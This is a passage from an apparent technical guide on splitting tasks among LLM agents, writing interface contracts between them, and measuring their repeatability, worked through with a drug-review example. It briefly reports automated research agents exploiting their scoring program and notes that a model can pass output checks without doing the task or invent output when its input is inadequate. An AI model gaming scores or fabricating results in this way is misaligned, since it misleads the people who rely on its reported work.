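In a version of the drug review with five subtasks, screening comes first and has arrows to two extraction subtasks, one for blood pressure and one for side effects. The blood pressure figures go to pooling, and writing depends on both the pooled result and the side effects. Four of the five arrows are strong. The arrow from pooling to writing is critical, because the conclusions must fit the analysis. The average coupling is (4 × 0.7 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.76, and at most two subtasks can run at the same time. Yu's rules give a mixed plan, in which the two extraction subtasks run in parallel and everything else runs in sequence. With a sixth subtask and similar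 coupling, the rules would give a plan in which a lead agent directs subagents.

The grades are too coarse for deciding where to cut. A list of ten trial numbers and twenty pages of notes both count as strong coupling if the next subtask uses them directly. A better test is to write out what the next agent would have to know. After screening, the extraction agent needs little more than a list of eligible patient groups. An agent writing the conclusions needs to know why the analyst left out a trial, how much the result depends on one large study, and which assumptions were doubtful. If that explanation would be nearly as long as the analysis, one agent should do the analysis and write the conclusions. It can also repeat part of the analysis when it finds that a sentence lacks support.

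Subtasks that depend on each other in a loop belong together for the same reason. For example, screening might depend on whether a trial reports adults separately, which an agent discovers only during extraction, but extraction depends on screening. The developer can merge the two subtasks, or break the loop by adding an earlier subtask that lists the patient groups in each report.

A graph of inputs and outputs can also omit a decision that two subtasks share. In the Flappy Bird example from Yan's 2025 article, one subagent drew the bird and another drew the background. Neither needed the other's output, so the graph would have no arrow between them, but both depended on an art style that nobody had chosen. If choosing the style were a separate subtask, with arrows to both drawing subtasks, the graph would show the dependency. Developers therefore need the list of decisions before they draw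 the graph.

Yu's results give modest support for grading the coupling. On SWE-bench Verified, the full system solved 52.6% of tasks, compared with 50.3% when every arrow was graded 0.5. But a single model that voted among several attempts, with a similar token budget, solved 51.5%. All the models were small ones from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may draw better graphs or need them less.

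### Cutting long documents

Developers often cut a long document by length, because its structure is unknown until somebody has read it. They divide it into chunks, give each chunk to an agent, and have another agent merge the answers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM*, separate the resulting losses into three factors:

share of the ideal score that survives = T × A × M

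Dividing the input into chunks loses some of the ideal score because some answers depend on several chunks, and T is the share that remains. A (for aggregation) is the share that remains after the answers are merged, and M (for model) is the share that remains after the mistakes of the agents reading the chunks. If T is 0.95, A is 0.90 and M is 0.80, multiplying them gives 68% of the ideal score. Perfect reading would raise this to 86%, but perfect merging would raise it only to 76%, so a developer with these numbers should work on the reading.

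Xu and colleagues define T as the best result that any merging could achieve from perfect answers about the chunks, so T depends on what the agents have to return. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the two chunks are 3, 8, 9 and 5, 7, 12. If each agent returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the merging agent receives only 8 and 7, and the right answer, 5, is lost. The same cut works if each agent returns its two smallest numbers instead, because the merging agent then receives 3, 8, 5 and 7.

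Chunking did not work for a task in which models had to name a masked character in a long script. The clues lay in exchanges throughout the script, so the models reading the chunks would have had to pass nearly the whole text to the merging agent. Xu and colleagues tested overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens with one model and found little benefit. Chunking did help with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, where weaker models reading chunks often beat a stronger model reading the whole text.

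The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o, handled long inputs much worse than current models, which need chunking less. But even a current model cannot recover a clue that the cut left in another chunk, so dependence between chunks now matters relatively more.

If chunking still looks worthwhile, a small trial can find a good chunk size. Xu and colleagues tried several sizes on a few documents and compared the one that scored best with the best size for the whole collection. For Llama 3.1 70B on one set of questions, a trial on five documents was enough to find the best size, 16,000 tokens. A trial on three documents selected 2,000 tokens, which lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.55.

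### How far to split

None of these methods specifies when to stop splitting. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a stopping rule called contract-first decomposition, under which an agent may delegate a subtask only if the result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the subtask until every piece suits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The agent should do short, predictable and unimportant tasks itself, because negotiating and checking can take more effort than the task is worth.

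In the drug review, nobody can directly verify an answer to "How well does the drug work?" The team can split the question into a pooled result, which a statistics program can recalculate, and the figures behind it, which a person can compare with the trial reports. Splitting still further, into finding the right page, the right table and the right cell, would add handoffs without making the figures easier to check. (It could affect how often the whole chain succeeds, which is a separate calculation.)

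Further splitting does not help decide whether the drug's benefit justifies its side effects. The team can verify how much the drug lowers blood pressure and how many patients it makes dizzy, but it still has to weigh one against the other. An agent that followed the rule literally would keep splitting this judgement forever. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, usually need a person to specify what is wanted and give repeated feedback. The sensible way to apply their rule is to split off everything that can be checked and give the remaining judgement to a person.

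The rule works less well for tasks whose value depends on how their parts relate. Suppose two of the 40 reports describe the same patients because the researchers published their trial twice. Every figure matches its source and every module meets its contract, yet the pooled result counts those patients twice. The team can add a subtask, with its own contract, that looks for duplicates. Checking every pair of reports would take 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 comparisons, but a program could find most duplicates faster by comparing the trials' registration numbers.

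Splitting a task into smaller parts makes each part easier to check, but it also creates more relations between parts, and at some point the whole task becomes harder to check. If the team splits each of the 40 records into five separately checked fields, it has 200 parts and 19,900 pairs of parts. Most of these pairs are harmless, but someone has to work out which ones are not.

Some relations cannot be checked by adding a test. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) endorses contract-first decomposition but gives three examples of work that looks complete and still fails the client. Code may run but break functions that worked before, a report full of charts may rest on an unsuitable analysis, and a student may not understand a complete mathematical solution. Rerunning the old tests can reveal the broken functions, but an expert has to judge the analysis as a whole, and inspecting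 the solution will not show what the student has understood. Both papers are proposals without experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how often the rule leads to a good split.

Contract-first decomposition can also conflict with information hiding. For example, a patient's age, the dose and the length of the trial are easy to check separately, so a developer might create three eligibility modules. A change in the eligibility policy could then affect all three. It is better to run the three checks inside one eligibility module, since a check does not need its own module.

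### Fixed and revisable splits

Everything so far assumes that a developer can see the structure of a task before the work starts. Researchers who organised online workers met the limits of this assumption before language models could do such work. Crowdsourcing platforms split jobs into very small tasks and passed them to strangers in a fixed workflow. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues observed that these workflows suited only goals simple and modular enough for someone to define the whole path in advance. For open-ended goals, they organised workers into roles, teams and hierarchies so that people could adapt the plan as they went. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) likewise argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that workflows constrain complex work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers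 to apply lessons from crowdsourcing to chains of model calls, and recommends adaptable structures for jobs that need creativity.

Anthropic's experience with automated researchers in 2026 is consistent with this history. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. They reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

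During development, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made plans, wrote code, ran a quick test, ran the full training, analysed the results and started again. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the workflow led them to plan and run a full experiment. Without it, they first tested the assumption with a quick check that used few resources. The team calls the finding preliminary. It comes from patterns in their development logs, with no figures and no test at full scale.

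The agents made faster progress and reached a higher final score when the researchers gave each one its own broad research direction, because undirected agents soon converged on a few kinds of idea. But a long list of specific ideas, written in advance, made the results much worse. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and the agents wasted computing time on them. A fixed program scored every submission, so the researchers could leave the method open and still compare results, although the agents found ways to exploit the scoring. The finding therefore counts against prescribing the order of steps inside a module, but not against fixing what the module must deliver.

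Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make an agent reconsider a split while the work is under way. The client may change the task, a data source may become unavailable, a subagent may exceed its budget or stop responding, or an intermediate result may fail its check. They recommend keeping alternative plans ready for such cases. Switching wastes finished work and takes time to arrange, so a small improvement in the plan may not justify it. A revised split is also harder to test, because if an agent divides the job differently on every run, a module that worked well in one run may not exist in the next.

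A pilot can provide some of the benefits of both. The drug-review team could process five reports, revise the modules, and then keep them fixed for the other 35. If some of the first five present blood pressure only as a graph, the team can add a module for reading graphs then, instead of discovering the need after 30 reports. The eligibility rule needs more caution than the rest of the design. Medical reviewers normally settle it before they see any results, since otherwise they could choose the rule that makes the drug look best. The team can revise the module that applies the rule, but it should settle the rule itself before anyone calculates a pooled result.

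## Writing the interface

After deciding how to divide a task, a developer has to specify what each module will receive and what it must return. Software engineers often do this with contracts, which they developed for programs that do exactly what their code dictates. A language model fills gaps in its instructions with guesses, so its contract has to cover details that a programmer could safely omit for a conventional program.

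### Design by contract

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared calling a module to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must supply a package that weighs no more than 5 kilograms and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and must pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. The contract protects the client, who can insist on delivery, and the courier, who can turn away a package that weighs 6 kilograms.

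In software, the client is the program or agent that calls the module. A contract can contain three kinds of condition:

- A precondition is what the caller must ensure before the call. If it fails, the caller is at fault and the module owes nothing.
- A postcondition is what the module must achieve by the end of the call. If it fails after a correct call, the module is at fault.
- An invariant is a condition on stored data that must hold before and after every operation, though an operation may break it briefly while it runs. If a correct call begins with the invariant true and ends with it false, the module is at fault.

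The record module in the drug review could have all three. An agent saving a record must give the trial's registration number (precondition). Afterwards, the store must contain the new record (postcondition). The store must never hold two records for the same group of patients in the same trial (invariant). An agent that leaves out the registration number is at fault. But if the store ends up with two records for one group, the fault lies with the record module, which should have replaced the old record with the new one, since the precondition did not require the agent to look for an earlier record.

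Meyer made each condition the responsibility of one party only. Textbooks of the time often recommended defensive programming, in which every module checks for everything that could go wrong, even if its caller has already done so. Meyer objected that redundant checks add code, which creates more places for faults. He also ruled out hidden clauses. If a caller meets the stated preconditions, the module must deliver the result without imposing further conditions.

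Meyer treated every violation as a bug that a programmer can find and remove, but a language model may satisfy its postcondition 99 times and violate it on the hundredth run, even when its instructions contain no mistake to correct. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, checks only preconditions by default while a program runs, because published libraries are normally well tested, whereas the programs that call them may be new. A language model is more likely to make mistakes than the code that calls it, so a developer should check its outputs on every run. Redundancy also matters less here, since a few lines of code that test a model's output are far simpler than the model.

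Meyer's rule for replacements applies almost unchanged. A new version of a module must require no more of its callers than the old version did, and deliver at least as much. Suppose a team switches to a cheaper model in the module that reads trial reports. If the old model could read scanned pages and the new one needs plain text, the precondition has become stronger, and some calls that used to be correct will fail. If the old module supplied a quotation for every figure and the new one supplies only some, the postcondition has become weaker, and any module that relies on the quotations may fail.

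### What the contract should contain

Liu (2026) proposes in *Contractual Skills* that contracts for companies' agents should cover permissions, points at which a person must give approval, the evidence an agent must provide, and rules for handing work on. Liu argues that such controls are hard to review or test when they are buried in informal prose. For most subtasks, a contract needs to cover format, meaning, context, tools, budget and failure.

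The easiest part of the contract to write is the format of each value, such as a whole number, a date or a list of at most ten titles. The contract must also state what each value means, including its unit, what it counts and what a minus sign indicates.

A subagent starts with an empty context window, so the contract should list the documents and earlier decisions that the caller must pass on. It may also need to list information to withhold, because an agent that has seen the results of 39 trials may interpret an ambiguous report on the fortieth to match them.

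The contract should name the tools the module may use and any side effects it may have. A side effect is a lasting change that a module makes besides returning its result, such as saving a file or sending an email. Side effects are harder to control when several agents work at once. In Meyer's example, a caller checks whether a queue has room and then adds an item, but on a parallel system another caller may fill the queue in between. Similarly, two agents could both find that a trial is missing from the store and both save it. It is safer to make checking and saving a single operation inside the record module.

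A budget limits the tokens, actions or minutes a module may use. The contract must also specify what the module returns when it reaches the limit, since otherwise half-finished work can be mistaken for finished work.

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes a simple rule for handling failure. Given a valid input, a module always returns either a valid output or an error state, written ⊥. This rule is for modules written as deterministic code. A module that reads documents needs more possible outcomes, because it can work correctly and still find that the document lacks the answer or supports two different answers.

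*ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working contract for agents that operate phone apps, with a budget and a way to report failure. A large model divides the job into subgoals and passes them to a small, cheap model. Each subgoal comes with a completion condition, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and any text the small model must enter. The small model picks actions from a list until it returns DONE or BREAK. A program checks each DONE signal, for example by confirming that the required text is in place. The program also interrupts the small model after 12 actions, or earlier if the same screens keep appearing. The large model then receives the reason for the interruption and can revise the subgoal.

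On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 kinds of phone task, ScopeAct succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the best of ten alternatives. ScopeAct cost about $0.10 per task, while the six alternatives that used paid models and succeeded more than 80% of the time cost $0.40 to $0.86. Zhang compared whole systems, so the results don't show how much the contract contributed.

### What schemas and protocols enforce

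A schema is a machine-readable description of the form data must take. Many model providers offer structured outputs, which restrict what a model can write so that its answer fits a schema. Stoica and colleagues point out that these schemas typically describe the syntax of an output, not its semantics.

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, such as databases and search engines. Its current rules, in *Tools* (2026), date from July 2026, and its roadmap schedules the next release for March 2027. Each tool has a name, a prose description and an input schema, and may have an output schema. The server providing the tool must check the tool's inputs. If the tool has an output schema, the server must return structured results that fit it, and the client (the application using the tool) should check that they do.

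One of the protocol's examples shows the limits of these checks. A weather tool's output schema requires the temperature to be a number, and a description gives the unit as Celsius. If a server returns a Fahrenheit reading of 30 on a freezing day, the result fits the schema, and the model will report hot weather. A developer could set a maximum of 60, which would catch a Fahrenheit reading of 72 but not one of 30.

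| Part of the contract | What the protocol provides | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Input schemas and optional output schemas | Deciding whether to write an output schema |
| Meaning | Descriptions in prose | Checking that values match the descriptions |
| Context | Requests that carry their own information | Working out what the module needs to know |
| Tools and side effects | Notes on a tool's behaviour, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server | Withholding tools that could do harm |
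| Budget | Limits on how often clients may call a tool | Limits on the tokens or steps in a subtask |
| Failure and doubt | Two kinds of error, and a way to request more input | Reporting an uncertain or missing answer |

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the 2026 revision lets schemas use any keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data formats. A developer can therefore require a sample size when a status field has the value "found" and leave it optional otherwise. But JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two values in the same result, so the developer needs a few lines of ordinary code to check that a trial analysed no more patients than it recruited.

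The same revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, which had let a server connect one request with the next. A tool that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket's contents, can now return an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The protocol's guidance recommends stating in the tool's description how long a basket lasts. This puts information in the interface that might otherwise have stayed hidden in the server.

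The protocol separates errors that a model can probably fix from those it probably can't. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error. A departure date in the past produces a tool execution error, with a message explaining that the date must be in the future. The client should pass this message to the model so that it can try again. A developer should therefore treat "the trial report does not give this figure" as a normal result, because if it is classified as an execution error, the agent may keep trying until it produces a number.

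Many servers do less than the protocol allows. A June 2026 survey of 22 popular servers, *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, found that eight returned structured data only as text, with no output schema for a client to check it against.

### Contracts and subagents

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts on skill packages. A skill package is a folder of reusable knowledge, with a short description, a file of instructions, and supporting material such as scripts. An agent can use a package either by loading the instructions into its own context and following them, or by starting a subagent with the instructions and whatever input the subtask needs.

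The tasks came from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in fields such as software engineering and healthcare. The benchmark includes packages for each task, which raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points but lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks. Most of these packages describe relevant knowledge but do not specify the inputs they need or the outputs they should produce.

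Piriyakulkij and colleagues made a second set of packages. They ran agents based on GPT-5.3 Codex three times on each of the 87 tasks, collected the successful runs, and had other models turn these into step-by-step instructions with input and output contracts. This worked for 64 tasks, and all the results come from those. One package converts a security scanner's findings into a standard list. Its contract requires the path to the scanner's report, the severity levels to include and the list's columns. The output is a list of records with eight named fields, including the affected software package, its version and the severity of the flaw.

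The tests covered small open models (three sizes of Qwen3.5, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B) and larger ones, including several GPT-5 models, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.6. With the original packages, every model did at least as well when the instructions were loaded into the main context as when it used subagents. With the new packages, subagents did better, and the gain was largest for the smaller models.

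For stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, the longest context in a run was shorter with subagents on more than 80% of tasks. For weaker models, the reduction was smaller, and sometimes the longest context was longer with subagents, probably because these models often stopped before finishing when they worked in a single context, which kept it short. When the experimenters filled the main context with descriptions of irrelevant tools, accuracy fell less with subagents than without them.

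The price was a substantially higher total number of tokens, because the main agent had to repeat information to each subagent.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of contracts, because the new packages also differ from the old ones in giving step-by-step instructions and in their other content. Separating these effects would require adding contracts to the original packages and testing the new packages without their contracts. The new packages also came from successful runs on the same tasks that Piriyakulkij and colleagues then used for testing. Instructions based on a known solution may divide into self-contained steps more neatly than instructions for a new problem, which could favour subagents even though both methods used the same packages. None of the 64 tasks was one that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed in all three attempts.

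A smaller test with Qwen3.5-9B fits the same explanation. The experimenters organised the packages into libraries, some of which had entries that only pointed to other entries. The best results came from loading these pointer entries into the main context and running the packages with contracts as subagents. So a developer might reserve subagents for subtasks with clear inputs and outputs, and keep general advice in the main agent's context.

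The two sample contracts that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print have no clause for failure. Their standard subagent prompt also forbids a subagent to finish without reporting its output, which could encourage it to invent output when the input is inadequate.

A longer contract does not necessarily cost much more to run. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) shortened skill packages by up to 54% on 40 SkillsBench tasks, and the cost per task stayed the same or rose slightly. Developers therefore have little reason to leave out a failure clause to save money.

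### Finding ambiguity

A contract can cover all six matters and still be ambiguous. Comparing several runs on the same input can reveal the ambiguity. If the model follows a second interpretation in a fifth of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 49% in three runs (1 − 0.8³) and 89% in ten. Comparing runs can't reveal a misreading that the model makes every time, as in Richter and Papadakis's programming tasks.

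A module can also send back questions. In Stoica and colleagues' example of a journey from Venice to Paris, the model can respond by asking which cities the user means and how they want to travel. The Model Context Protocol specifies a way to do this. A tool returns a request for input, such as a form for a username, and the client repeats the call with the answer. But questions interrupt the work, and 40 copies of a module might each send the same one. A developer can instead give a model the draft contract and a few real inputs, ask what is unclear, and clarify those points in the contract.

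Alternatively, the module can state its assumptions and continue. In the Venice example, the model gives a travel time and lists the cities and means of transport it assumed, so the user can see what to correct. This suits a large batch of work if someone reads the assumptions. If the module returns them in a separate field, a program can group them and a person can settle each one once. Asking and stating assumptions both cover only the choices the model identifies.

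Writing examples with correct answers does not depend on what the model notices. In 2022, Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for descriptions of tasks that could help researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend. Submissions ranged from translating mathematics into plain English to finding inputs that make another model misbehave. Each description had to contain:

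- a context, which identified the user and what they were trying to do;
- an input type, such as a link to a paper;
- an output type, such as a summary of the paper;
- optionally, limits on information, such as excluding documents published after a certain date;
- between 2 and 20 instances, each pairing an input with the ideal output.

One contributor proposed a tool for finding the background knowledge a reader needs to understand a paper, and split the work into three subtasks: identify the paper's high-level concepts, list the prerequisites of each concept, and explain them. The input to the prerequisite subtask was originally going to be only the concept's name. But when the contributor tried to write instances for concepts such as the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a group, it helped to know where the concept had appeared. The contributor concluded that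 the input might have to be "[concept], as used in [paper]". For example, a reader who meets the Shapley value in an essay on charities may need much less mathematics than one who meets it in a proof.

The instances also raised a problem with the output, which the contributor had wanted to be the single concept that required the most background. For an essay about the Shapley value, that might have been computability (the study of which problems a computer can solve at all), which the essay mentioned only in a footnote. The contributor decided that a list of up to ten concepts would be more useful.

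This is the experience of one contributor, who found the examples very hard to write and was unhappy with the results. But the difficulty was informative, because it came from questions the task description had left open. Ought expected that tasks written without trying to automate them would fit language models poorly, and would ideally have developed the tasks and the automation together.

### A contract for reading trial reports

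In the drug review, the outcome module reads a trial report and returns the trial's size and the drug's effect. A first draft of its contract might read: "Extract the sample size and the drug's effect on blood pressure. Return a whole number called sample_size and a number called effect." Two reports are enough to show that this draft is inadequate.

The first report describes a trial of 200 patients, half of whom took the drug and half a placebo. After 12 weeks, the researchers measured 92 patients in the drug group and 88 in the placebo group. Average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, had fallen from 152 to 138 mmHg with the drug and from 151 to 146 with the placebo. The sample size could be 200 or 180. The effect could be −14 (the fall in the drug group), −9 (the difference between the two falls) or −8 (the difference between the final pressures),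 and each could also appear without the minus sign. That makes 12 possible outputs, all of which fit the draft. If the module returned −14 where the review needed −9, it would overstate the effect by more than half.

In the second report, the researchers measured patients only at 8 weeks, when the drug had lowered pressure by 6 mmHg more than the placebo, and at 24 weeks, when the difference was 11 mmHg. The draft gives no reason to prefer either figure. Adding "after 12 weeks" to the draft makes the problem worse, because the module must still return a number and the report has no 12-week result. The module might return −6, the result from the closest date, or interpolate linearly between the two results and return −7.25.

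A complete contract deals with both reports:

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the number of patients and the drug's effect on systolic blood pressure for one group of patients in one trial. |
| Inputs | The full text of one report, including tables and appendices; the name and dose of the drug; a description of the patient group from the eligibility module. |
| Information withheld | Results of other trials and any pooled result. |
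| Format | A status, which is found, not_reported, unclear, unsuitable_design or out_of_budget. If the status is found: n_drug, n_placebo and week (whole numbers); effect, ci_low and ci_high (numbers); quotations and assumptions (lists of text). Otherwise: a reason (text). |
| Number of patients | n_drug and n_placebo count the patients whose data produced the effect, not everyone who joined the trial. |
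| Effect | The average change since the start of the trial with the drug, minus the same change with the placebo, in mmHg. A negative number means that the drug lowered pressure more. ci_low and ci_high are the limits of the 95% confidence interval. |
| Time | Use the measurement closest to week 12, from weeks 10 to 14 only. Return its week. |
| Evidence | Quote the passage or table row behind each number. If a number required a calculation, quote the figures used. |
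| Tools and side effects | Text search within the report and a calculator. No web access. Do not save anything. |
| Budget | 50,000 tokens. If they run out, return out_of_budget and no figures. |
| Failure and doubt | Return not_reported if the report lacks a required figure, and do not estimate it. Return unclear if the report supports two different answers, and give both in the reason. Return unsuitable_design if the researchers did not assign patients at random to separate drug and placebo groups. |

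If the first report gives a confidence interval from −12 to −6, the module should return 92 and 88 patients, week 12, an effect of −9, and those limits. For the second report, it should return not_reported, with the reason that the researchers took measurements only at weeks 8 and 24. The developer can keep both reports and their correct results as examples, and add another whenever a new report contains a case the interface doesn't cover.

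The contract requires a confidence interval partly to prevent confusion between standard errors and standard deviations. A program can calculate the standard error by dividing the interval's width by 3.92, which gives 6 / 3.92 = 1.53 here.

The contract makes unsuitable_design a normal result rather than making random assignment a precondition, because the caller would have to read the report to check that precondition, and reading reports is this module's job. The calling program saves the record, so rerunning the module after an error will not leave a duplicate in the store.

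A schema can enforce the format clause, and a short program can test whether the effect lies between the two limits and whether each quotation appears in the report. Neither can check whether the module counted the right patients, and a model can sometimes pass such tests without doing the task properly.

Later changes to the contract need as much care as a new model does. If the pilot turns up reports that give blood pressure only as a graph, the team might add a graph_only status so the calling program can send those reports to a module that reads graphs. By Meyer's rule, this weakens the postcondition, because existing callers have no instructions for the new result. The team should update every caller before the outcome module starts returning graph_only.

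## Making each part repeatable

Even a module with a complete contract may lack repeatability, which is the degree to which it gives acceptable results every time it runs on the same or equivalent input. A developer can demand repeatability more or less strictly:

- Identical output means that every run returns the same text, character for character.
- Equivalent output means that the runs agree on everything the caller uses, though their wording may differ.
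- Output that meets the contract means that every run satisfies every clause, even if the results differ in ways the contract allows.

Suppose the outcome module in the drug review reads the first trial report twice. Both runs return 92 and 88 patients and an effect of −9, but one quotes a table and the other quotes the abstract. These outputs are equivalent for the program that pools the results. Two runs of the writing module might also produce different reports that both meet the contract. But an outcome module that returns −14 for the same trial on every run breaks its contract every time, even though its outputs are identical.

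Most callers need only output that meets the contract. Identical output across runs is surprisingly hard to get, and it is mainly useful for debugging, because it lets a developer replay a failure exactly.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text, but on most services it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to how computers add. They keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

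A model's answer to a given request depends slightly on how busy the service is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one. Engineers often blamed this variation on the graphics chips that run the models, which do many additions at once and might finish them in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result never changed.

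The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the answers were still equivalent at that point.

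All 1,000 texts were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This software is slower, though. A job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output cut a server's total throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to go through the slower software too. It proposes generating text at full speed, rechecking it periodically with a deterministic method, and going back whenever the two disagree. According to *CoRun* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer deterministic modes, and DeepSeek uses deterministic execution to debug its V4 model.

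Outputs can also diverge when the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this even when requests were sent one at a time, so batch size was not the cause. Above temperature zero, the program also picks tokens at random by design. Fixing the seed of the random number generator removes this randomness but leaves the numerical differences, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these differences matter most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible. A contract that leaves only one reasonable answer should therefore make a module somewhat more stable, even on an ordinary server.

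### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a module succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a module that succeeds 80% of the time, pass@8 is 99.9997% and pass^8 is 16.8%. Pass@k is the right measure if a reliable test can pick out a successful run, and pass^k is the right one if every run's result goes straight to a user or another module.

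The estimate of pass^k from n runs with c successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. The formula is correct on average but very erratic for a single task, since nine successes would have given 20% and ten would have given 100%. Running each task many more than k times, or averaging over many tasks, makes the estimate more reliable.

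Two modules with the same average success rate can also behave very differently. One might always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Pass^10, the chance that all ten attempts at a task succeed, is 60% for the first module and 0.6% for the second. Predictable failures are easier to handle because the developer can send those tasks to a person or another module.

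Agents in 2026 were still inconsistent when they repeated the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, which means it completed about 42% in some runs but not others.

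*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, running each one five times on every task. The tasks came from a set of general research questions and a simulated airline help desk. Each task's consistency was scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for every model, and the newest models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were not reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. A module that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

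Rabanser and colleagues also varied the input. Most models performed well despite simulated technical faults, such as a tool timeout, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. One rewritten question began "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" A test of repeatability should therefore include reworded inputs as well as exact repeats.

Making the model deterministic did not make agents repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this with three small models and measured the share of tasks each completed on all three runs. The share rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still completed some tasks on one run and failed them on another, so something outside the model must have varied. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the computer's screen lowered the share for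 Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions with explicit success criteria helped every model in the study that received them. GPT-5's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took these criteria from the program that scored the tasks. An ordinary user could not do this, but whoever writes a contract can, because they decide what counts as success.

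### A million moves without an error

If a module succeeds on most runs, a developer can make it more reliable by running it several times and taking the most common result. One demonstration used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In tests from 2025, leading reasoning models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

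Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with a system called MAKER. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and handled each move as follows:

1. A program sends the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
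3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. When one answer has three more votes than any other, the program accepts it and sends the new position to the next call.

The strategy works for any even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

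Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves and used those rates to estimate its cost. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini was so much cheaper per call that it could do the job for thousands of dollars less. The full run had no errors.

### Why voting works

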